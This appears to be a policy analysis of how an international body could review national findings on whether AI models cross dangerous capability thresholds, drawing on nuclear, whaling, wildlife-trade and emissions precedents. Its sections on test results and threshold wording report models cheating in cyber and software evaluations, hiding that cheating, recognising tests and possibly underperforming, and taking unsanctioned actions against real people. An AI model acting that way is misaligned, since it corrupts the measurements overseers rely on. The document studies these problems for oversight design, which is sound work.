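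A government that carefully weighs the harm to its own people would thus probably suppress fewer than the assumed half of such reports. The conflict of interest is greatest in doubtful cases, where the chance of crossing is between 16.7% and 50%. In these cases, officials can act in good faith by their own country's standards and still impose a risk that other countries would refuse. They would not need to falsify anything, because a short time limit, like the one in Model M's test, might be enough to produce a finding of "not crossed".

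### When "crossed" is the convenient answer

A government may want a reason to restrict its own developer. On 12 June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those employed by Anthropic, and that the company disabled customer access to both. A partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government about a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

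The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with it on protocols and releases for future models also, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The two sides were already on bad terms. In April, the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he began leading the testing institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company.

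The case shows that a home government can gain bargaining power by declaring its own developer's model dangerous, so a reviewing body could not assume that "crossed" is always an admission against the government's own interest. The case does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, and the Department of Commerce imposed the controls without a capability finding by the institute.

It could still treat the two findings differently, because the developer will contest a false "crossed". The developer knows the model, has the test records and loses money every day the halt lasts. Nobody with the same knowledge has a comparable motive to contest a false "not crossed". A government that wants to restrict its own company can also usually do so under national law, as this one did, without inventing a finding for an international body.

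False alarms would also have to be very common before they changed the decision. If officials in the example turned a tenth of the "not crossed" reports into "crossed", the chance of crossing after "crossed" would fall from 77.4% to 65%, still far above all three cut-offs. These false alarms would halt 63 more harmless models, and the developers' complaints would be the main protection against that.

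The case is harder when a state's developer is behind its foreign competitors, because the state might willingly report that its own model had crossed the threshold if every stronger foreign model then had to stop too. Such a finding would serve the state that made it, so the reviewing body should examine it as closely as a finding of "not crossed".

### Rivals on the reviewing body

Close review of findings of "not crossed" would give other governments an opportunity to stop a competitor. A rival's claim that a model has crossed a threshold is as self-serving as the home state's claim that it has not. American officials describe some of the foreign systems they test as "adversary" systems, and Chinese officials would have little reason to judge an American model more favorably.

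If national reporting is honest, a reviewing body that rejected every clearance would halt 630 harmless models to catch 60 that had crossed. Suppose a needless halt does harm *c* and a missed crossing does five times as much. Rejecting every clearance would then do 630*c* of harm, more than twice the 300*c* from accepting them all. Asymmetric deference is therefore useful only if the reviewer can tell a weak clearance from a sound one.

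States with competing developers could recuse themselves when the body decides on a rival's model, and the body could require the others to identify a specific defect in the finding before rejecting it. This would work reasonably well with twenty or thirty members. In an agreement between only the United States and China, no neutral member would remain, so the two governments would have to appoint outside testers acceptable to both.

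### What the home institute knows

The home institute may understand the model better than any reviewer does. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Marta Ziosi and co-authors that an institute may be able to run tests needing deep access and security clearance only on models built in its own jurisdiction. They conclude that institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results. A reviewer that distrusted every finding of "not crossed" would discard the best evidence.

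But greater expertise does little to make up for a lack of candour. Suppose the institute in the example improved its tests until they caught 95% of real crossings. With honest reporting, the chance that the threshold had been crossed despite a finding of "not crossed" would fall to 2.3%, well below the 16.7% cut-off. If officials still suppressed half of the "crossed" reports, the chance would be 19.1%, which is hardly better than before and still above the cut-off.

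The home government can also protect its institute's advantage. In September 2026, the Greek news site Enikos relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them.

### Will testers stop looking?

An institute that expects foreign reviewers to challenge every finding of "not crossed" may record less, avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it, or report that a crossing "cannot be ruled out" whenever it can. Developers may be less willing to hand over their models, which in the United States they do voluntarily. Hindustan Times reports that White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of models.

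This is the most serious objection, because strict review could make findings less reliable by worsening the testing, and worse testing does as much damage as dishonesty. If fear of review led the institute to catch only half of real crossings, the chance that the threshold had been crossed despite an honest "not crossed" finding would be 19.2%.

The agreement could reduce this danger by giving lighter review to institutes that hand over their full logs, including the runs that went against their conclusion, than to those that send only a summary. It would also have to make a credible finding a condition for continuing, so that a state could not avoid a halt by testing badly or not at all. Otherwise, close review would penalize only the institutes that test.

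### The option of testing again

In the example, the reviewing body can only order a halt or give permission to continue, but in practice it could also order another test if it had access to the model. Suppose an independent tester with the same accuracy repeated the test after a suspect clearance. The chance that the model had crossed the threshold would fall from 21.3% to 5.7% if the result was "not crossed" and rise to 68.4% if it was "crossed". Either result would settle the decision, since the cut-off is 16.7%. By the same arithmetic, the second test would be worth running if it cost less than about half as much as a needless halt.

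A second test is less useful after a finding of "crossed". A result of "not crossed" would lower the chance of a crossing from 77.4% to 43.2%, still far above the cut-off, so the halt would continue whatever the second tester found. This holds whenever a missed crossing does at least a third more harm than a needless halt, even if the institute is completely honest. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it on findings of "not crossed", and can do so without accusing anyone of bad faith. Two further results of "not crossed" in a row would lower the chance to 14.5% and justify lifting the halt, so the developer could still overturn a mistaken "crossed".

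These figures assume that the second tester's mistakes are independent of the first's. A tester that copied the home institute's tools and time limit would tend to miss the same crossings, so its agreement would add very little evidence. The calculation treats crossing as a yes-or-no fact and every missed crossing as equally harmful, although a model just over the line may be much less dangerous than one far beyond it. It also leaves out delay, which can be the main drawback of a second test for a developer waiting to release its model.

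## How do other international bodies check findings that favour the state making them?

Under several treaties, a state already makes the finding that allows its own activity to continue. Governments report that no nuclear material is missing from their plants, that their whalers are doing research, that their exports do not threaten a species, or that their economies emitted a certain amount of greenhouse gas. Each government gains from a favourable answer, as an AI developer's home state would from a finding that a model had not crossed a capability threshold. The international bodies that check these findings have powers ranging from taking their own samples to doing little more than asking for an explanation.

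### Nuclear material

IAEA safeguards are checks to ensure that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have accepted them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their agreements follow a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

Under IAEA safeguards, the state itself measures the uranium and plutonium entering and leaving each section of a plant, takes stock at intervals, estimates its measurement error and reports the results. An IAEA article traces this arrangement to a 1970 committee, which wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

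Under paragraph 7, the agency must verify the "findings of the State's system". It must make its own measurements and observations, and take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Inspectors may read the records, measure the material, check the calibration of the state's instruments and obtain duplicates of its samples. They may also have the agency's own standard samples analysed, which can show whether a laboratory gets the right answer. Nuclear Engineering International describes how inspectors routinely count and measure fuel assemblies and containers, then compare the results with the declared figures.

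The deference in paragraph 7 affects how much the inspectors do. They must make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily, and the agency sets the number and length of routine inspections partly by how well that system works. The criteria include how independent the plant's operators are of the national accounting system and whether the state's reports agree with the agency's own results.

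The template also limits routine inspections. For a plant that processes plutonium, the limit is generally 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 kilograms could receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms up to 1,200. A good national system can reduce the agency's work within this limit, but it doesn't replace the agency's measurements.

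On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points in the plant that the state and the agency have agreed in advance, and the state can reject individual inspectors. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection with wider access. The two sides then consult. If they cannot agree and the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can call on the state to act without delay.

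Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report how much nuclear material is unaccounted for in each section, with the limits of accuracy. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that there was none. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, but the state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration. An AI agreement with the same rule would allow action when the international body could not verify that a model had not crossed a capability threshold, once the home state had had a chance to supply better evidence.

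In 1992 North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two further sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's Board of Governors referred the case to the Security Council in April. By taking its own measurements, the IAEA had detected a false declaration within a year, but it could not make North Korea comply, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

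Inspectors found a different weakness in Iraq in 1991, when they discovered a secret weapons programme in a state whose declared material they had been checking for years. A state's accounts could be accurate and still omit the material that mattered. In March 1995 the Board reiterated that safeguards should verify the "correctness and completeness" of states' declarations (IAEA, 2013). A reviewer of AI findings would have the same problem if it checked every run of Model M while the developer kept a stronger model that no institute had tested.

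### Whales killed for science

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, but Article VIII of the whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan ran a research programme in the Antarctic from 1987 to 2005, then immediately began a larger one, JARPA II. Australia challenged JARPA II before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which decided the case in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

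The finding under review was Japan's own conclusion that killing whales served science. Japan granted the permits to an institute that it had long subsidised and supervised. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee comments on such permits but cannot block them. In 2005, 63 participants in the committee declined to review the plan for JARPA II because the committee had not yet finished evaluating the first programme, JARPA.

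The Court had Japan's research plan, the two governments' arguments and the testimony of their experts. It made no measurements and did not hear directly from the scientists who had designed the programme. When one judge asked what work Japan had done on methods that do not kill whales, Japan pointed to two documents, a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement within the Scientific Committee and an unpublished paper from 2007 about the earlier programme.

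Japan at first claimed a margin of appreciation and argued that the Court could reject its decision only if it was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable and supported by "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". The phrase comes from the WTO Appellate Body's 2008 hormones ruling.

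The Court asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It declined to judge whether those aims were worthwhile or whether Japan had chosen the best way to achieve them. But it required Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

The longest part of the judgment compares the number of whales Japan planned to kill with its reasons and its actual catch.

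| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season and 103 in 2012–13, with an average of about 450 |
| Fin whale | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of zero | None |

The earlier programme had a target of about 400 minke whales a year in its last decade. Japan said it needed twice as many because JARPA II would study the Antarctic ecosystem and competition among the three species. Japan then caught no humpbacks and very few fin whales, but changed neither its aims nor its minke target. It also told the Court that a smaller catch could still give useful results over a longer period or with less accuracy. The Court thought this cast further doubt on the need for 850 minke whales a year.

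Some of the targets did not match Japan's own calculations. Japan calculated in its research plan that it would need at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpback whales a year to detect a particular change in the age at which they mature, but it set the target at 50 for each species.

The minke target depended heavily on choices that the plan barely explained. To detect a fall of 1.5 percentage points a year in the pregnancy rate of mature females, starting from 90%, Japan's scientists needed 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. They chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species. During the case, Japan gave several reasons for choosing six years and withdrew one of them. Its own expert, Lars Walløe, called the period "arbitrary".

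The Court objected that such choices consistently led to a figure of about 850 and that Japan had not justified most of them, but it did not hold that six years was wrong. These findings supported Australia's theory that Japan had settled on the total first. The scientific output was also limited. By the time of the case, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales in JARPA II and could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales. By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

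Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, disagreed with the majority's method and its view of the convention's basic character. He would have presumed that Japan acted in good faith and left the scientific assessment mainly to the government that issued the permits and to the Scientific Committee. In his view, a flawed research programme was still research. Yusuf (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, objected that the majority had applied an "extraneous and undefined standard of review" when it should have relied on the convention and its guidelines.

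Yusuf's objection is a good reason to write the standard into an agreement. Owada's argument is weaker because the Scientific Committee could not reject a permit and generally took no formal position when its members disagreed. Deferring to Japan and the committee would therefore have left nobody able to correct a bad decision.

The majority's method could be useful for AI tests. A reviewer could ask whether all the institute's choices in testing Model M, such as the time limit, the number of attempts and the tools, consistently made a crossing harder to detect, without having to decide that eight hours is the right limit. But the Court judged JARPA II against Japan's own aims, and a home state could choose aims that suit its test. The institute that tested Model M wanted to compare it with earlier models, and a four-hour limit serves that aim well. An AI agreement would therefore have to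 set the aim itself, for example to find the most that a model can do.

The judgment had a limited effect on whaling. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific and left room for future programmes that met the convention's requirements. Völkerrechtsblog (2015) described a renewed push by the Japanese authorities a year later. At the end of 2015 Japan began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. By then it had excluded disputes about living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

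### Exports of threatened species

Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a state may permit the export of a species listed in Appendix II only after that state's scientific authority advises that the export "will not be detrimental to the survival of the species". This advice is called a non-detriment finding. According to CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*, the scientific authority must also monitor exports and recommend limits that keep the species at a level consistent with its role in the ecosystem.

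The convention's Animals Committee and Plants Committee can review these findings. They select a species and the countries that export it, usually because the trade is large or has risen sharply. CITES writes to each country to ask for the scientific basis of its finding, and the country must "clearly explain how you are able to arrive at a conclusion" that the trade does no harm. The committees can also use trade records and outside studies, but they have no inspectors with a right to enter a country and count the animals.

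If the exporting state cannot justify its finding, the committee recommends measures with deadlines, such as an export quota or a survey of the population. If the state does not carry them out, the Standing Committee, which represents the member governments, can recommend that all parties suspend trade in that species with the state. Importing countries enforce the suspension at their own borders, so it does not depend on the exporter's cooperation.

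The queen conch, a large Caribbean sea snail fished for its meat, went through such a review. In 2003 the CITES Animals Committee placed Honduras, Haiti and the Dominican Republic in its category of most urgent concern, because they were exporting conch without good evidence that their stocks could sustain it. That September, CITES recommended that its members stop importing conch from all three. Honduras and the Dominican Republic later regained market access, and Honduras resumed exports under a quota linked to surveys of its stock. Haiti was still suspended two decades later. The species remains a concern, and at its 78th meeting the Standing Committee agreed to put renewed decisions on queen conch to the next conference of the parties, according to CITES.

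The threat of losing a market gave Honduras a reason to produce better evidence. Haiti's long suspension may reflect the country's limited capacity to survey its waters as much as the state of its conch. An AI agreement that put the whole burden of explanation on the home state could similarly penalise a country with a small institute, even if its developer's model was below the threshold.

### Greenhouse gas inventories

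The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, at first for 2008 to 2012. Each country calculated its own emissions in an annual inventory. A low figure made the country's target easier to meet and could leave it with spare emission permits to sell.

International teams of experts reviewed the inventories, and no member could be a national of the country under review. The teams checked whether the inventory was complete and followed the methods of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. They could question officials, ask for the underlying data and visit the country, but they did not measure emissions themselves.

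Article 5.2 of the protocol provided for "adjustments" where a country had not used the agreed methods. Under rules the parties adopted in Montreal in 2005, a team that found a problem first described it to the country. The country then had six weeks to respond and could submit a corrected estimate. If the problem remained, the team calculated a replacement figure.

The replacement was deliberately unfavourable to the country. The team multiplied its own estimate, or one of the figures behind it, by a factor from an agreed table. The factors ranged from 1.02 to 1.37, with larger ones for more uncertain estimates. If the team thought a country's landfills had emitted 100,000 tonnes and the factor was 1.21, it would enter 121,000 tonnes. For the base year, which the protocol used to calculate a country's allowance, the factors lowered the estimate instead, because a high figure would have helped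 the country.

If a country rejected an adjustment, the Enforcement Branch of the protocol's Compliance Committee decided the matter. The country could also replace an adjusted figure later by submitting a better estimate that the reviewers accepted. If adjustments raised its reported total by more than 7% in a single year, it could lose the right to trade emission permits.

Review teams under the Kyoto Protocol made few adjustments to countries' emissions figures, largely because countries preferred to correct the figures themselves. The Protocol's Enforcement Branch was willing to act when the problem lay in the whole national system. In April 2008 it found that Greece's arrangements for compiling its greenhouse gas inventory did not meet the rules, and it suspended Greece from emissions trading. It restored Greece's rights in November, after Greece had reorganised the system.

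The protocol was less effective against a country that was prepared to leave. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and so avoided the penalty for missing that target. The Paris Agreement, which now governs national climate targets, also has expert reviewers, but governments that had experience of adjustments under the protocol chose not to let reviewers replace a country's figures.

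### The four systems compared

| | Access | Independent measurement | Power to substitute a figure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Records and agreed points in plants, with wider access after consultation | Required | The agency reports its own figure for missing material | Report to the Security Council |
| Whaling judgment | Documents and experts that the parties presented | None | None, but the Court could reject the state's finding | Binding order to revoke permits |
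| CITES | The state's explanation, trade records and outside studies | None as of right | The committee can recommend a quota | Recommendation that all parties suspend trade |
| Kyoto inventories | Inventory, underlying data and country visits | None, but reviewers could recalculate estimates | Yes, with a conservative figure | Higher official emissions and, in serious cases, suspension from trading |

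Only the IAEA routinely measures what the state has measured. The Court and the CITES committees mostly examined the states' reasons, which they could do without settling the scientific question. Kyoto's teams could use the agreed methods to calculate a figure from other data, so they did not need to measure anything.

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, remain there or decay at a known rate, so a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts. AI testing has no equivalent check, so if testers fail to bring out a model's ability to break into networks, their records will not reveal the failure. An institute could present consistent logs of Model M's twenty runs and still have missed what the model could do with more time.

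Independent measurement does not require a physical quantity. In one respect it would be easier for AI than for plutonium or whales, because a reviewer could run an exact copy of the model. Repeating the home institute's test exactly would show whether the institute reported its results honestly, but not whether it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

The reviewing body could also adapt the IAEA's use of standard samples. It could give every institute the same reference model, which several skilled teams had already explored, and see how much of the model's known ability each institute found. If an institute found little, the body would review its other findings more closely. The comparison would be less exact than in a laboratory, because the first teams might have missed some of the model's abilities. An institute might also work harder on a model it recognised as a test.

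The practice of reporting the limits of accuracy would transfer easily to findings on AI capability. For Model M's success rate of 40%, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The interval would cover only chance variation between runs, so a reviewer could not use it to judge how much a short time limit had lowered the score.

Kyoto's conservative figures are the hardest feature to adapt. Multiplying Model M's 40% by 1.21 would give 48.4%, which is below the threshold, but multiplying it by 1.37, the largest Kyoto factor, would give 54.8%, which is above it. Kyoto's negotiators could base their factors on the known uncertainties of different emission sources, but nobody has a comparable table of uncertainties for AI tests. A mistaken factor would also do more damage for AI, because a small change in Model M's score could decide whether its developer has to stop, while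 a climate adjustment adds some tonnes to a national total.

A simpler version would apply only to gaps in the evidence. The reviewer could count the five runs that ran out of time as successes, giving thirteen out of twenty, unless the home institute reran them with a longer limit. As under Kyoto, the state would have a chance to replace the unfavourable figure with better data. This rule needs no table of factors, and it gives the home institute, which has the easiest access to the model, a reason to do the reruns.

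The consequences depend much less on whether anyone can count the thing under review. An AI agreement could let importing states act together, as they do under CITES suspensions, to keep a model out of their markets if its home state has not explained its finding. That would put commercial pressure on the developer even if the home state ignored the reviewing body. It would not stop the developer from training the model further or using it at home.

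## Which parts of a capability finding should be reviewed closely?

The bodies that check nuclear accounts, whaling permits and emissions figures examine some parts of a state's case more closely than others, and a reviewer of AI findings can do the same. A finding consists of test results, a conclusion about what ability those results show, a judgment about whether that ability meets the threshold as worded, and a response. The home institute has a large advantage over an outside reviewer on some of these parts and almost none on others.

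### Test results

The people who ran a test know best what happened in it. A reviewer who has read the logs will rarely have grounds to dispute the count, but it is harder to judge how much the count proves.

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. Suppose a treaty set its threshold at a true success rate of 50%. This result would not reliably show that the model was below the threshold, because a model with a true rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of ten-attempt tests. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 7% to 65%.

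The same score over a hundred attempts is much more informative. The interval narrows to about 21–40%, and a model with a true rate of 50% would score that low only about once in 25,000 tests.

| Successes | 95% interval | Finding against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 3% to 56% | Cannot rule out a crossing |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% | Cannot rule out a crossing |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% | Cannot rule out a crossing |
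| 30 in 100 | 21% to 40% | Not crossed |
| 40 in 100 | 30% to 50% | Cannot rule out a crossing, by a hair |
| 80 in 200 | 33% to 47% | Not crossed |

The ten-run rows all come from real tests of the same attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it three times and the later one six times, but even that doubling could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, with a true success rate near 45%, a gap that wide would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later checkpoint probably was better, because it also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had finished that simulation before.

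A reviewer needs only the counts and the threshold to do these calculations, so it can ask for more runs without claiming to know more about computer networks than the testers do. It doesn't have to question their tools, prompts or scoring, and the home institute can do the extra runs itself.

Extra attempts can be expensive, however. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so ninety more could use nine billion. The French institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to first work out which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A reviewer could likewise ask for more attempts only where they could change the finding.

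Testers can also stop as soon as a result is precise enough. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes software that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops elsewhere. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, though those benchmarks included sets of maths and science questions, and the reduction may be smaller for a 20-hour attack. The software requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success.

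The institute has to choose its stopping rule before it sees any results. A model with a true success rate of 50% scores below half in about 38% of ten-run tests. If the testers can add ten more runs whenever the first ten don't score below half, they can report a score below half about 51% of the time without falsifying any runs.

The reviewer should also see transcripts, because nobody can tell from a count of successes how a model achieved them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes broke the rules of the institute's cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder puts the rate of cheating between 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its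 knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It also says that models often fail to admit cheating when asked, so a reviewer could not rely on a model's own account.

### From a score to an ability

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the test limits the model's performance every time. The most common limit is the budget of tokens the model can use per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the newest models' time horizon on the institute's narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Time horizon here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. If a treaty had set its threshold at eight hours, the same models would have fallen below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

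The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the tasks that matter most for a dangerous ability. No model that AISI tested could finish the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute therefore regards a score as a lower bound if performance was still rising when the test stopped. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and that the institute expected further gains beyond that, so this score is a lower bound too. If the treaty concerned what the model could do at its best, a thousand runs at the same budget would have made the figure very precise without measuring that.

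Ten governments' testing bodies, including the American and British ones, have agreed on part of the remedy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to always use the same scoring criteria, but to decide whether to hold prompts and settings constant based on what they want to learn. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. If the agreement called for measuring the most that a model can do, a reviewer could cite this guidance against the four-hour limit in Model M's test.

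The guidance has two large gaps for this purpose. It covers neither the interpretation of results nor agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The Network's members plan to work on agentic testing next. For now, a reviewer would have agreed standards for multiple-choice questions but hardly any for simulated cyberattacks.

A home state could fairly complain that elicitation never ends, since testers can always try a larger budget or a better prompt. To address this, the agreement could set a rule for when testers have done enough. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving as the budget grows. Some results do level off, as on a set of health questions where every model reached its best score within the usual budget.

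A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then hold back, if its training has led it to expect that a high score brings restrictions, or it could look for the scoring system instead of doing the task. Either would make its score a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was running in. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, according to AISI's summary. A reviewer can ask whether the transcripts contain such reasoning, but its absence would prove little. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and a model could presumably recognise a test without mentioning that either.

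Safeguards are the easiest condition to check. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests, and a model that fails a test with the filters on may pass with them off. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. OpenAI confirms that the purpose was to measure underlying capability. If the agreement halts training, testing without filters is right, because a thief who copies the model can run it without them. If the agreement only restricts release, a state could argue for testing the product that customers will receive, but it would then have to show that users can't get round the filters.

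The same exercise shows why a home institute might refuse to test under the most realistic conditions. During the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation. A reviewer that required open internet access for every test would be asking the institute to accept that danger. The reviewer should therefore accept a closed test if the testers can provide a substitute for what the model would have found online.

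The last step is to infer from the simulation what the model could do in the real world, and AISI's April report does this well. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could break into well-defended ones, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also recognized that Mythos Preview's failure to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers.

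The inference from a low score to a weak model needs the closest factual review. A low score can also come from a small testing budget, an active filter or a badly chosen prompt, and an institute under pressure to clear its country's developer can leave these explanations unexamined. National testers have more expertise than the reviewer, and their judgement deserves some weight, but the reviewer should still ask the institute to address each plausible alternative explanation and test any it cannot rule out.

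### The threshold's wording

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column compares the estimates with an invented threshold of 24 hours.

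| Scoring of the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Threshold of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not crossed |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported | Crossed |

Two institutes could agree on what the model did in every run and still reach opposite findings. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, placing the model below High, a lower threshold in the same category. These judgements may well be right, but a treaty that required a measured horizon would have had no reliable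 figure to apply.

All three scoring rules have a weakness. A model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it, so counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The best rule also depends on which ability the treaty covers. Stealing the answer to a programming task is poor evidence of programming skill. But if the threshold concerns cyberattacks, a model that breaks into the testers' systems to get the answer has carried out a cyberattack. AISI would still label the run as cheating because the model went beyond the scope of the exercise. That label is sensible for scoring the exercise, but it does not determine whether the model has the ability the treaty covers.

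There is a strong case for a single international interpretation of such terms. The parties accepted the same threshold, and a state that could choose its own scoring rule could choose it after seeing the results. The Network's members have also accepted that scoring should always be comparable, which would be hard to achieve with ten national definitions of success.

The case for national latitude is stronger here than in most treaty disputes, because testing methods change faster than governments can negotiate. AISI's earlier estimates of progress on cyber tasks used 2.5 million tokens per task, a budget it now considers too small for the newest models. An official interpretation that fixed that figure would have gone out of date within months. National testers will also encounter new kinds of cheating before an international body does. And an international interpretation isn't necessarily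 neutral. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the American institute's own efforts, and that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the talks.

These arguments support flexible test methods, but not a different meaning of the threshold for each state. The reviewing body could decide the meaning afresh, after hearing from all the institutes, and apply it to every state, while leaving the choice of tools and prompts to the testers. When a new problem arises, an institute could propose a scoring rule and publish it before running the tests that count. This would use the institutes' experience while preventing a government from choosing a definition to fit a result.

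### When the institute cannot rule out a crossing

Most of the ten-run results above support neither "crossed" nor "not crossed". If an agreement allowed only those two findings, institutes would have to claim more certainty than they have, so it needs a third finding, "cannot rule out".

OpenAI has made such a finding about its own model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits for them in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring and arranged outside tests. On 1 September,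 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evidence had led the company to conclude that the model did meet the threshold.

The doubtful finding lasted 25 days. It led to immediate precautions and to tests that resolved the doubt, which is how a treaty version ought to work. The final finding did not stop the release. OpenAI launched the model two days later with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

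OpenAI was applying its own threshold but described it differently in August and September. The August text refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and to critical systems. The September summary mentions neither and refers to flaws in many well-protected systems. This may be only a simplification for general readers. In a treaty, though, a bank's website and a power station's control system could both count as well protected, while only the control system might count as critical.

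A finding of "cannot rule out" can rest on two kinds of doubt, which should be treated differently. If the institute has made only ten attempts, more testing will probably remove the doubt. The institute should have to name the missing evidence, seek it and report again by a deadline, much as a government must when it relies on the WTO's rule for provisional food measures. If a model has succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, the institute has plenty of evidence, but the model is close to the threshold. More attempts might settle the question, though a model with a true success rate of 49% would need thousands. The agreement would have to specify what happens to models that are too close to call, taking into account the consequences of each kind of mistake.

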